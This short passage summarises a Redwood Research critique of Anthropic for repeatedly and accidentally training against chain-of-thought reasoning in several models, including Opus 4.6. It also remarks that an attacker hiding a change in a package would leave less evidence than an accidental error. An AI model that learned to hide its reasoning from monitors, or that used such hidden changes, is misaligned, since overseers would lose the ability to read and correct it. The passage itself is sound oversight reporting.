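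*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, criticizes how long the fault went unnoticed. It points out that a separate error had already exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's rollouts, mostly near the end of training, and argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after finding that error. The criticism is fair, since the later discovery involved three models. Anthropic could still identify the environments involved, but an attacker who hid a change in a package would leave investigators less evidence than an ordinary programming error would.
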